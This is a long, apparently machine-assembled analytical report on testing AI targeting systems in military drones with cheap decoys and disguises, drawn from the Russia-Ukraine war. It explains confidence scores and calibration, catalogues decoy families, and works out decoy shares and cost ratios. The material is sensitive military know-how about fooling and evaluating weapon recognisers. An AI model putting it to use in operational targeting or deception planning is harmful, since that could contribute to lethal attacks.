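# Testing AI targeting systems with cheap decoys

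## How an AI targeting system decides and where a decoy enters

A decoy is an object or signal that an army makes so that its enemy will mistake it for a real military target. Examples include plywood guns, inflatable launchers, and small drones that return the radar echo of a much larger drone. Armies in Ukraine and other recent wars have used cheap decoys to make the enemy waste weapons, time and attention. Part of the appeal is financial, which analysts express as a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side spends on an engagement divided by the amount the other side spends.

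For most of their history, decoys had to fool a person, usually a pilot, a gunner or someone studying aerial photographs. Now an AI model, the recogniser, often processes the sensor data first, finding objects and naming their type. This gives decoys a second use, in testing. A recogniser that performs well on pictures of real tanks and tractors may still make mistakes on an object that is neither. A tester can build a decoy from a few sheets of plywood and see whether the recogniser reports a howitzer with full confidence or flags the object for a person to check.

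### From the camera to the strike

The chain begins with a sensor, usually a daylight or thermal camera on a small attack drone; larger systems may carry radar. The recogniser draws a box around each region of the frame that might hold an object (detection), then assigns the contents a type (classification). Many models do both in a single pass. The recogniser also gives each classification a confidence, a number between 0 and 1.

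To produce that number, the model computes a raw score for every type on its list, and a formula turns the scores into values that add up to one. A common formula, the softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Raw scores of 3 for howitzer, 1 for truck and 0 for tractor give confidences of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Unless the designers put "plywood howitzer" on the list, the model has to classify a plywood howitzer as one of the other types. The 0.84 measures only how far the howitzer score is above the others, not how often the model has been right.

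The system then acts if its confidence in the match reaches a threshold. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026) describes a scene in which the model produces a high-probability match to enemy hardware, "enough to trip the engagement threshold", and the drone locks onto the image and dives. Below the threshold, the system can hold, which for a drone means flying on. If the drone has a radio link, it can also send the picture to a person and wait for an answer. Without a link, it can only strike or fly on.

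The object's distance matters a great deal at every step. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press a screen of Russian combat vehicles with a percentage above each. The percentages were lower for vehicles in the background and reached 90% for some in the foreground. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard explained that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels in size.

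Developers disagree about how far away these systems can recognise a target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained two months later that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras and airframes may explain much of the gap, and some of these sources had a product to sell. At long range a plywood barrel and a steel one may fill the same few pixels, so the result of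 a decoy test means little unless the distance is reported with it.

### Making the false look real, and the real look like nothing

A decoy is a false object meant to raise the recogniser's confidence that it has found a real one. Disguise is meant to lower that confidence by making a real object look unlike anything the model has learned. A photograph in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) shows a Russian military vehicle in zebra-like stripes, which the caption describes as an attempt to disrupt AI-assisted targeting. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at ISW, told Euromaidan Press that Russian crews put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, so that the aircraft would no longer match the clean image in a drone's memory. Neither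 case includes a measurement of whether the paint worked.

Disguise causes misses, while a successful decoy causes a false engagement, which is a strike on something other than the intended kind of target. The term also covers strikes on civilian objects that nobody built to deceive. A third method, spoofing, acts earlier in the chain. The deceiver sends or reflects false radar, heat, radio or satellite navigation signals so that the sensor produces false data, which the recogniser may then process perfectly. Spoofing and decoys overlap, since a heated plywood gun imitates both the appearance and the heat of a real one.

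A system that consults a person only when its confidence is in the middle range may not do so for a good decoy or a good disguise. A good decoy scores high and goes straight to a strike, while a vehicle disguised with stripes scores low on everything and the drone flies past. Raising the confidence required for a strike helps against crude decoys but much less against careful ones.

It is unclear whether recognisers resist decoys better than people do. In a study that drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, CSIS wrote that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. A year later, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press anonymously that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Both may be true, because the officer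 was describing missed targets, and a model can miss many real tanks and still reject most decoys. We can't tell from the interviews, which is a reason to run tests that count missed targets and accepted decoys separately.

Such tests also need to group decoys into families. A decoy family is a set of decoys that share one design and deceive in the same way. Fifty plywood howitzers built from the same drawings are one family, even if they stand in different fields. An adaptive deceiver watches which decoys work and changes them accordingly, so a recogniser that has learned to reject last month's plywood decoys may not reject the new ones.

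### What to do with a confidence

Hipp's company says that its model can identify Russian targets "with over 80% certainty". This could mean the confidence score shown on the screen or how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated when the two match. If it gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 40 should be right. If only 30 are, the model is overconfident at that level, and a commander who reads 0.8 as "right four times in five" will see nothing on the screen to correct the mistake. Calibration can only be checked over many answers, and the result is specific to the conditions in which they were collected.

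The remaining terms describe what a system does when it should not answer. Suppose a system receives 200 images and gives no answer on 40 of them, which is called abstention. It passes 25 of those 40 to a person, which is called deferral, and takes no further action on the other 15. It decides the remaining 160 itself, so its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, is 80%. If 8 of those decisions are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate among those decisions, is 5%.

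Selective risk is nearly useless without coverage. A system that answered only the 20 easiest images and got them all right would have a selective risk of zero but a coverage of 10%, and most armies would have no use for it. The person's accuracy matters too, because the system's own error rate excludes the 25 deferred images whether the person decides well or badly.

In this report, it counts as an error when the recogniser labels a plywood howitzer as a howitzer, even if the copy looks perfect from the air, because the weapon fired at the decoy is used up either way.

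### How much the machine decides in late 2026

Most of what people call AI targeting in Ukraine is narrower than the chain above. The operator first picks the target. With machine vision, as ISW describes it, the drone then stores an image of the target and stays pointed at it, even when the target moves. The drone finishes the flight alone, which is valuable because jamming is heaviest near the target and usually cuts the video link there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, states that armies have so far used machine vision at scale only in this last stage.

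Lock-on can fail even when no one is trying to deceive the system. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment into a pile of debris, according to ISW.

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, classifies weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system may find, recognise and follow objects, but an operator decides whether to attack. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. Moving from one arrangement to the next takes little engineering. A credit-card-sized computer of the Raspberry Pi 4 class can keep a drone on an object that an operator has chosen. Detecting and classifying objects takes a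 more powerful module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is also an ordinary civilian product. Once a drone can do this, removing the operator's approval requires no further hardware or software, according to the study.

According to the same study, even an error rate of 25% would not trouble an attacker with enough cheap weapons. An army with drones to spare and little concern for what else they hit may see abstention as a fault. This objection to building systems that abstain weakens as weapons become scarcer or more expensive, and it does not apply to an army that takes the law of war seriously.

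Where a decoy enters also depends on the person's role. In a lock-on system, the plywood howitzer must first fool the operator, because the tracker only follows a patch of the image, whatever it shows. Where the recogniser proposes a target and a person approves it, the decoy must get past both, though the person may already be inclined to approve after seeing the box on the screen. In a weapon that selects its own targets, the decoy only has to get past the recogniser.

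Weapons of this last kind are now appearing, though sources disagree on how far along they are. Euromaidan Press concluded in April 2026, after more than a dozen interviews, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (mid-2026) first states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that a first-person-view strike typically involves three to six people. Some pages later, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements are consistent only if the meaning of "fully autonomous" changes between them, from a system that plans and flies a whole mission towards a goal to one that picks its own target at the end.

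There is considerable evidence for the narrower meaning. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian examinations of intercepted Russian V2U drones, which had no communication parts for operator control but did have computers powerful enough to run recognition software. Observers had also seen V2Us select targets independently. In an interview cited in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), the Ukrainian electronic-warfare adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He called it a question of time before the long-range Shahed drones did the same. By late November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN had relayed Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets. Nearly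 all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but also an interest in how the world sees the war.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction with less publicity. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that ten Ukrainian drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it fields no such systems. Yet Meduza reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The official position may depend largely on the distinction between testing such systems and fielding them.

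### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times later reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. According to experts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

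The drone was a Molniya. Meduza reports the reasons Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators gave for their conclusion. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in the wrecks. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images it used to stay on course and read code that showed which kinds of targets it was trained to attack. Three days after the strike, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) described the same design in a drone Ukraine had shot down: a camera, a computer, no operator link, and a separate charge to destroy the machine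 if someone opened the cover.

On this account, people chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. The Insider adds that the system had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching one.

The missing antenna and the radio silence make it unlikely that anyone was steering at the end, and reporters photographed Jetson modules in the wreckage of two such drones. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Claims about what the recogniser detected in its last seconds, and with what confidence, rest on Ukrainian experts' reading of code, which is better evidence of what the system can do than of what it did that afternoon. The claim that this was a first also calls for caution, given the V2U attacks in May and the disputed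 Ukrainian test two years earlier.

It is also not clear that the drone mistook anything, and nobody has reported a decoy. If the account is right, the recogniser was looking for propane tanks at a real petrol station, as its operators intended, and a flight failure determined where the drone exploded. Better calibration would not have saved the three people, because the operators chose to attack a petrol station before the recogniser processed any images. The evidence, as far as it goes, does show that a system of this kind has been used in war with no person available to confirm the target. The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether this drone fits that definition depends on whether the target was the station or the tank.

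### An assumed case: the plywood howitzers

Real cases like this one lack the numbers a tester needs, so the following example and all its numbers are invented. Suppose an army is considering a drone whose recogniser searches for towed howitzers. The recogniser "flags" an object when it reports a howitzer with a confidence at or above the threshold. In validation, a trial on labelled images that the developers kept out of training, it flags 90 of 100 howitzers and 5 of 100 ordinary objects, such as tractors and trailers. In the field, the enemy has set out plywood howitzers, and the recogniser flags 70 of 100 of them.

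The validation set contained no plywood, and the false alarm rate of 5 in 100 came from tractors. A buyer who read that figure correctly but expected the same rate in war would have been badly wrong. Disguise would instead lower the 90. The case deliberately omits how many real howitzers stand among the plywood ones. Without that number, nobody can say what share of the drone's flags in the field point to a real gun.

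## Choosing the decoys from what has been used in war

A real enemy has paint, heating wire, radar reflectors and radios as well as the plywood howitzers of the assumed case, so a tester needs a list of what armies have used. It matters who reports that each trick worked, since most reports come from one of the warring sides or from people who make decoys. It also matters whether the trick deceived a person or a machine, which reports seldom make clear. For example, a video of a drone hitting a wooden gun does not show whether an operator or a recogniser chose the gun.

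Sorting the cases by the sensor they deceive is practical because a decoy can only test a system that has that sensor. A radar reflector is useless for testing a drone that carries only a camera. All the cases below come from the war between Russia and Ukraine, so a tester who expects to fight in a desert or at sea would need to add others.

### Shape

In June 2023 pro-war Russian channels spread a video of a drone apparently destroying a Ukrainian tank. Ukrainian footage then showed a laughing soldier pointing at the burning wreck and saying that the Russians had hit his wooden tank. Both armies have used many thousands of full-size decoys like this, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. Copies of the M777, a towed howitzer that Western allies gave Ukraine, are among the most popular. Ruslan Klimenko's volunteer group has supplied about 160 of them, and Klimenko says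 two people can assemble one in three minutes without tools.

Pavlo Narozhny, whose group also builds plywood M777s, claims that one of them survived hits by at least 14 Russian Lancet drones during more than a year at the front. Soldiers kept mending it with sticky tape and screws. The figure comes from the decoy's maker, and even if it is right, it leaves out every Lancet that flew past and attacked something else. In the assumed case, we can calculate a rate because the system flagged 70 of 100 plywood howitzers, but the field record doesn't show how many Lancets came across the decoy. If these Lancets worked like most attack drones in this war, an operator picked the target on a video screen, so the decoy fooled people rather than an AI targeting system.

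Inflatable models are lighter and quicker to set up, but a hit easily destroys them. A plywood gun stays in place after a hit, with patches and splintered edges, and a tester should photograph it in that state too.

The BBC reports that, for some types of weapon, at least half of those in the field are decoys. It doesn't say which types, or who did the counting. The assumed case doesn't specify the ratio of real howitzers to decoys, but if the BBC's figure held for howitzers, there would be at most one real howitzer for every plywood one.

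The most elaborate copies are of Patriot, the American air defence system that Ukraine relies on to stop ballistic missiles. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers deployed to support the mission that assists Ukraine, described them for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Ukrainian units build fake radars and launchers from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. When a drone is at altitude, the crews and analysts watching its video can't tell a copy of middling quality from the real thing. Someone may spot the fake on a second viewing, but by then the real unit has had time to fire or move.

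Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and still had working ones. The two officers take this discrepancy as proof that the decoys succeed. It suggests that they do, but the Russian officials may also have exaggerated, or counted a single destroyed launcher as a whole system. The officers do not link any of the claimed kills to a particular decoy.

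The full-size F-16 mock-up at Kanatove airfield, in Ukraine's Kirovohrad region, belongs on a tester's list of decoys, but there is no clear evidence that it fooled anyone. A Russian BM-35 attack drone struck it on 26 January 2026. *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, cites open-source analysts who identified the aircraft as a mock-up. The drone reportedly had a satellite link through which an operator could steer it in real time, so anyone the mock-up fooled was a person, not a targeting system. But the Russian unit wrote in its original post that the object was a mock-up for training Ukrainian technicians, so the operators either knew what they were attacking or found out before they posted.

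### Surface

Tyres and paint disguise real equipment, so they are meant to make a targeting system fail to recognise it. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, dates the first tyres on Russian bombers and strike aircraft to around August 2023, well before Ukraine's attack on the air bases in June 2025. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when tyres are put on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

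Moore's example is unusual among field reports because it comes from an official outside the two armies and concerns a machine's failure. It is still weak evidence. Moore presented it as a textbook example in a talk about training data, gave no error rate, named no model, and did not describe any drone or missile that missed a bomber because of its tyres.

Photographs of the striped trucks appeared on social media in late May 2026. They show Ural and KAMAZ lorries with white paint over the dark green, in straight zebra bands or swirling leaf shapes that usually cover the wheels and tyres as well. From 1917, Britain painted warships in similar patterns to confuse submarine officers looking through periscopes. The paint on the trucks is presumably meant to confuse an AI system that recognises targets.

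Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and sensing at the University of Texas, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the recogniser was trained on. A good plywood howitzer works by resembling those images closely. A trial therefore needs both the striped truck, to test whether the recogniser's output changes when something is unfamiliar, and the plywood gun, to test whether it misidentifies something that looks familiar.

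The effect of the stripes is likely to vary. Newdick notes that infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, may not register the pattern at all. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an expert at RUSI, the British defence institute, told France 24 that the effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat. The paint may do harm against drones flown by people, because a striped truck is more conspicuous to the human eye than a green one. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) stated in July that remote human operators still flew the drones on the battlefield.

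Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life", because developers would retrain the recogniser on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians would then change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. Newdick suggests that a drone could even be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Moore is less hopeful for the side with the drones and has warned that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once the pattern changed.

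The disagreement depends on whether an army can repaint its trucks faster than the other side can collect pictures and retrain, and none of them estimates how long either takes. One truck can be repainted quickly, but a whole fleet takes longer, and in the meantime the retrained drones can find the trucks that still have the old stripes. But a pattern used on only ten trucks may last a long time, because the enemy will struggle to gather thousands of pictures of it. A tester should therefore include at least one pattern that the developers have never seen, and record when each picture entered the training set.

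### Heat and radar

Volunteers from the People's Front, a Kremlin-backed movement, have made dummies in military uniform with heating wire around the torso under the jacket, so that they look roughly as warm as a body to a thermal camera. The Russian firm Rusbal makes decoys that give off heat like an engine's. The BBC describes both but reports no attack on either, so for now they are evidence only of what armies expect to deceive thermal cameras.

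Newer mannequins are the first decoys here that observers have tied specifically to self-targeting drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported in November on footage of improvised roadside positions in occupied territory, where mannequins in military gear stood in for the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel that published the footage thought it was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves. That is a guess about Russian intent, and the report does not mention any drone attacking a mannequin or any mannequin being heated. Unheated mannequins might fool a daylight camera but not a thermal one. Heated and unheated mannequins are separate families of decoy because they deceive in different ways.

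Radar decoys are far more common. Russia sends foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones alongside its armed Shaheds (which it also builds as the Geran). Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a layered ball that bends radar waves and returns them towards their source, so a small, cheap airframe produces an echo close to a Shahed's. Yuri Ihnat, the spokesman of Ukraine's air force, told the BBC that some of these drones looked as though schoolchildren had made them, but that on radar they looked the same as a lethal Shahed.

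The radar measures such a drone's echo correctly, and the mistake comes afterwards, when software or a crew member takes the echo for a Shahed's. *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, states that Ukrainian air defence systems cannot distinguish decoys from attack drones. But Ukrainian officials have published an approximate number of strike drones among the launches since September 2025, so somebody can tell the two apart, at least after the raid. They may use wreckage, flight behaviour or pictures from interceptor drones. The published reports don't explain the method. Knowing it would help testers of air defence software, because it would show which features give a decoy away.

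CSIS's *Russia Conducts Largest Air Attack on Ukraine to Date* mentions reports that Iskander ballistic missiles used new radar decoys to defeat Patriot interceptors. Such decoys are clearly meant to fool a machine, because a person has no time to compare radar echoes while an interceptor closes on a ballistic missile. CSIS does not report whether any interceptor followed a decoy.

### Radio and setting

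On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin made a false radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine to find out who held a trench that Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy the next day. The Ukrainians knew that the Russians were listening, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and starting to check the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it.

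In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) concludes from this that a false signal can gather information as well as hide it. The account is first-hand and the reaction was plain to see, but the signal deceived soldiers with a radio receiver, and no recogniser was involved. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys to imitate tactical signatures, and argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. Yet Maurin also writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission deserves some weight because Maurin has a commercial interest in claiming that decoys work.

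False radio traffic can change which pictures an image recogniser receives, though not how it processes them. Alexander and Burlison's article opens with a Russian crew using electronic intelligence from a satellite to steer a video drone towards a supposed Patriot site. Rusbal makes decoys that imitate the radio traffic of soldiers' walkie-talkies. A reconnaissance system that goes wherever traffic is heaviest would be drawn to the plywood decoys on the assumption that troops were there. Real Patriot units in Ukraine keep their transmissions to a minimum, so a silent copy does not stand out.

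Much of what makes a decoy convincing is its surroundings. Ukrainian crews reproduce wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. An officer of the 33rd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC about a visiting commander who mistook decoys for real guns and demanded to know who had ordered the artillery deployed and where the M777s had come from. This is one of the best-attested deceptions on record because the commander was on the same side and his questions showed that he had been fooled. The same officer described removing real weapons such as mortars soon after use and leaving decoys in their place, so that the traces of firing are genuine.

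A team stays near the false Patriot sites to move the radar and launchers, and after a strike it tends to the wreckage as a real crew would. The Modern War Institute article opens with an undated scene, possibly a composite, in which Russian bloggers realize on a second viewing that such a site is fake. They notice the wrong kind of generator, interceptor missiles that appear to be wooden, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck to the destroyed radar.

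A person uses all of this to decide whether a gun is real. A recogniser may not, because it scores what lies inside its box, and ruts 20 metres away may add little to that score. If so, the toilets and crates would mostly affect the person who receives the doubtful picture. A tester can check this cheaply by photographing the same plywood howitzer twice, once in a bare field and once with ruts, crates and a few people walking about.

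### How many of the drones are decoys

The share of decoys matters because it affects how likely a flagged object is to be a real target. Good counts of decoys exist only for the long-range drones that Russia sends into Ukraine. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists launches for every month of 2025, but the official split between strike drones and decoys starts only in September. The strike figures for January to August are estimates, each equal to 59% of the month's launches, so they cannot show whether the share of decoys changed over that period.

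| Period | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoy share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 3,245 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 3,063 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 3,355 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 40% | Anokhin |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | about 4,280 | 35% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| May 2026 | about 8,150 | no count | 30–40% (estimate) | Frontliner; Militarnyi |
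| November 2026 | 6,421 | no count | unknown, probably low | Owl Insight |

Almost all of these figures trace back to the Ukrainian air force, so agreement between the sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Ihnat told the BBC that the split was "fifty-fifty", and in October 2025 he put the share of decoys at about 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The April figure comes from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It fits the count in *Prolonged Russian air strikes against Ukraine* (2026), by the Warsaw research centre OSW, where 1,430 of the 2,200 drones launched between 31 March and 8 April were Shahed-type. The May estimate is by the analyst Clément Molin, cited in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), and Frontliner put the share of decoys in large attacks at 35 to 40% that summer.

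The figures after that are less clear. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 Russian drones in November, about 44% of them jet-powered Gerans. The rest were propeller-driven attack drones and an unknown number of decoys, mainly Parodiyas, which Owl Insight judged "highly likely a low number". The total is also uncertain. Owl Insight covers night-time attacks, and its figures imply about 6,000 drones in October, whereas Ihnat announced more than 8,700 for that month. Daytime launches may account for the difference.

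The apparent fall in the decoy share may be real, since Russia has moved towards jet drones. *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 25 of the drones launched on the night before 2 December 2026 were not jets, so decoys of the Gerbera and Parodiya kind could have made up at most 32% of that wave. But the labels have also changed. The air force's report for 26 August, relayed by Censor.NET in *162 UAVs launched by Russian Federation over Ukraine*, lists Gerberas separately from "Parody"-type decoys. If the people counting no longer treat Gerberas as decoys, the share falls without any change in what Russia launches. Frontliner's figures for Russian production plans in 2026, about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys, give no sign that decoys are disappearing.

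The share of decoys also varies widely from night to night within a month. Anokhin writes that decoys typically make up a larger part of mass attacks, while strike drones can reach 80% of a small raid. The December figures fit this only loosely. Decoys made up 54% of 653 drones on 5–6 December, but 37% of a raid of almost the same size on 22–23 December and 38% of a raid of 138 drones on 13–14 December. A tester who fixed the share at the monthly average of 40% would learn little about a night like 5 December, so scoring a recogniser at several shares is safer. These figures are also no basis for setting the share of decoys among howitzers on the ground, where no comparable count exists.

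### Decoys that carry warheads

The Gerbera also shows that a decoy can be dangerous. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense*, Ukrainian military intelligence described it as a cheap machine for overloading air defences, but it was later given other tasks. Anokhin notes that some decoy drones carry small shaped charges and that they also do video reconnaissance. Ihnat says in The Public's *Half of the drones that attacked Ukraine at night* that a Gerbera can carry up to 5 kilograms of explosives. The Institute for the Study of War has reported Gerberas with cameras and radio control pursuing moving targets behind the front. Militarnyi reports that some decoys also help locate Ukrainian radars for the attack drones that follow.

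*Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described the Gerbera-2, a version of the decoy designed primarily as a weapon. It is larger than the original Gerbera, with a wingspan of 3 metres, and has a range of 1,200 kilometres, a 25-kilogram warhead and a rear-facing camera for detecting the interceptor drones that chase it. The agency says that a Gerbera-2 with a warhead turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September. Although the agency is a party to the war, it based its analysis on recovered wreckage, which is firmer evidence than most claims here have.

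Ukraine's decoys may raise the same problem. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026) notes that a Ukrainian Maya decoy drone reportedly exploded in Bulgaria that morning. It does not establish what exploded or whether the drone had a warhead.

Some decoys, unlike a plywood howitzer, can carry explosives, so a system can identify a decoy correctly and still respond to it wrongly. Suppose that air defence software learns to tell Gerberas from Shaheds and lets the Gerberas pass to save interceptors. That would usually be sensible with the original Gerbera, but the software could also correctly label a Gerbera-2 as a Gerbera and let it through with 25 kilograms of explosives. The answer key for such a trial should therefore record both what each object is and what it can do, and testers should fly an unarmed look-alike next to the armed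 version.

### The families to test

The best-documented successes on this list deceived people, most of whom were watching video. The only evidence about recognisers is Moore's general remark about tyres and some guesses about what the stripes and mannequins are for. Manufacturers and officials interviewed by CSIS said that software rejects decoys that fool the eye. If they are right, a decoy's success in the field is weak evidence that it will fool a recogniser. Maurin offers two hypotheses. An imitation may work at first, then fail once the other side has confirmed examples of it and trained a system on them. Even then, it may use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it. Success in the field is a reason to include a decoy in a trial, where testers still have to find out whether it works on a machine.

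The assumed army needs only part of the list. Its drone searches for towed howitzers, so plywood M777s come first, both bare and in a dressed position, and inflatable howitzers are the second family. A real howitzer painted with stripes would show how many guns the recogniser misses because of the paint. If the drone has a thermal camera, plywood guns with a heat source form another family. The army can leave out radar reflectors and false radio calls until it buys a system that reacts to them. The table lists the wider range of options, including disguises.

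| Family | Sense deceived | Reported by | Whom or what it deceived | Error to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood howitzer, bare or in a dressed position | Shape, setting | BBC, from makers and a Ukrainian officer | A visiting commander; probably Lancet operators | False engagement |
| Inflatable howitzer, vehicle or aircraft | Shape | BBC; UNITED24 Media | Unclear at Kanatove | False engagement |
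| False Patriot site with a working crew | Shape, setting | Modern War Institute, from two US officers | People watching low-resolution video | False engagement |
| Unheated mannequins at a roadside position | Shape, setting | Militarnyi, from a Telegram channel | Nobody, on present evidence | False engagement |
| Dummy with heating wire | Heat | BBC | Nobody, on present evidence | False engagement |
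| Unarmed drone with a radar reflector | Radar | BBC, Maurin, Frontliner | Air defence crews or their software | False engagement |
| Armed drone in a decoy's shape (Gerbera-2) | Shape | Rushton, from Ukrainian intelligence | Nobody, on present evidence | Armed drone let through |
| False radio traffic | Radio | Maurin, first-hand | Soldiers listening in | Search sent to the wrong place |
| Aircraft under tyres (disguise) | Surface | Newdick, citing a US official | Computer vision models, with no figures | Miss |
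| Truck or gun under stripes (disguise) | Surface | Newdick, Radionavigation Laboratory | Unknown | Miss |

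## Counting what deception costs

A plywood howitzer that fools the recogniser one time in ten may still be worth building if it is cheap and the weapon fired at it is expensive. Testers therefore need prices as well as error rates. The cost-exchange ratios below divide the firing side's spending by the decoy owner's, so a ratio above 1 means the firing side spent more.

### A plywood howitzer against a Lancet

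The plywood M777 decoys that Pavlo Narozhny's group builds cost about $500 to $600 each, and the Lancet drones that Russia often fires at them cost about $35,000, according to the BBC. A Lancet used on one of these decoys therefore costs about 58 to 70 times as much as the decoy.

This only covers decoys that are attacked, and Ukraine also pays for those that the Russians fly past. Fifty-eight decoys at $600 each cost about as much as one Lancet, so Ukraine spends no more than Russia if at least one decoy in 58 draws a Lancet. Decoys that survive attacks do better still. If Narozhny is right that one survived 14 Lancets, Russia spent $490,000 attacking it, more than 800 times what the decoy cost.

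These figures probably overstate how cost-effective the decoy is. The price comes from its makers and seems to leave out the lorry, the soldiers who set up and mend the plywood gun, and the danger they face near the front. The ratio also depends on the enemy choosing an expensive weapon. If Russian units attacked the same decoy with a $600 drone, the ratio would fall to 1.

### What a Gerbera costs

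Price estimates for the Gerbera, Russia's foam decoy drone, differ by up to a factor of 20. Army Recognition's *Russia’s Low-Cost Gerbera Kamikaze Drones Break Ukrainian Defenses Threaten NATO Frontier* gives $500 to $2,000, citing Ukrainian intelligence. Maurin puts it below $10,000, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) puts it at about $10,000.

Translation explains some of the spread in estimates of the Gerbera's price. In November 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence compared that price with the armed Shahed's. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence unveils unboxing of Russian Gerbera drone* (Romanenko, 2024) reports that the Gerbera was "tens of times cheaper", while the Kyiv Independent's *Russia trying to overload Ukraine's air defense with decoy drones* reports that it was ten times cheaper. If a Shahed costs $35,000, a Gerbera would cost $3,500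 if it were ten times cheaper and about $1,200 if it were thirty times cheaper. The Shahed's price is also uncertain, and Euromaidan Press puts it at $50,000 to $100,000.

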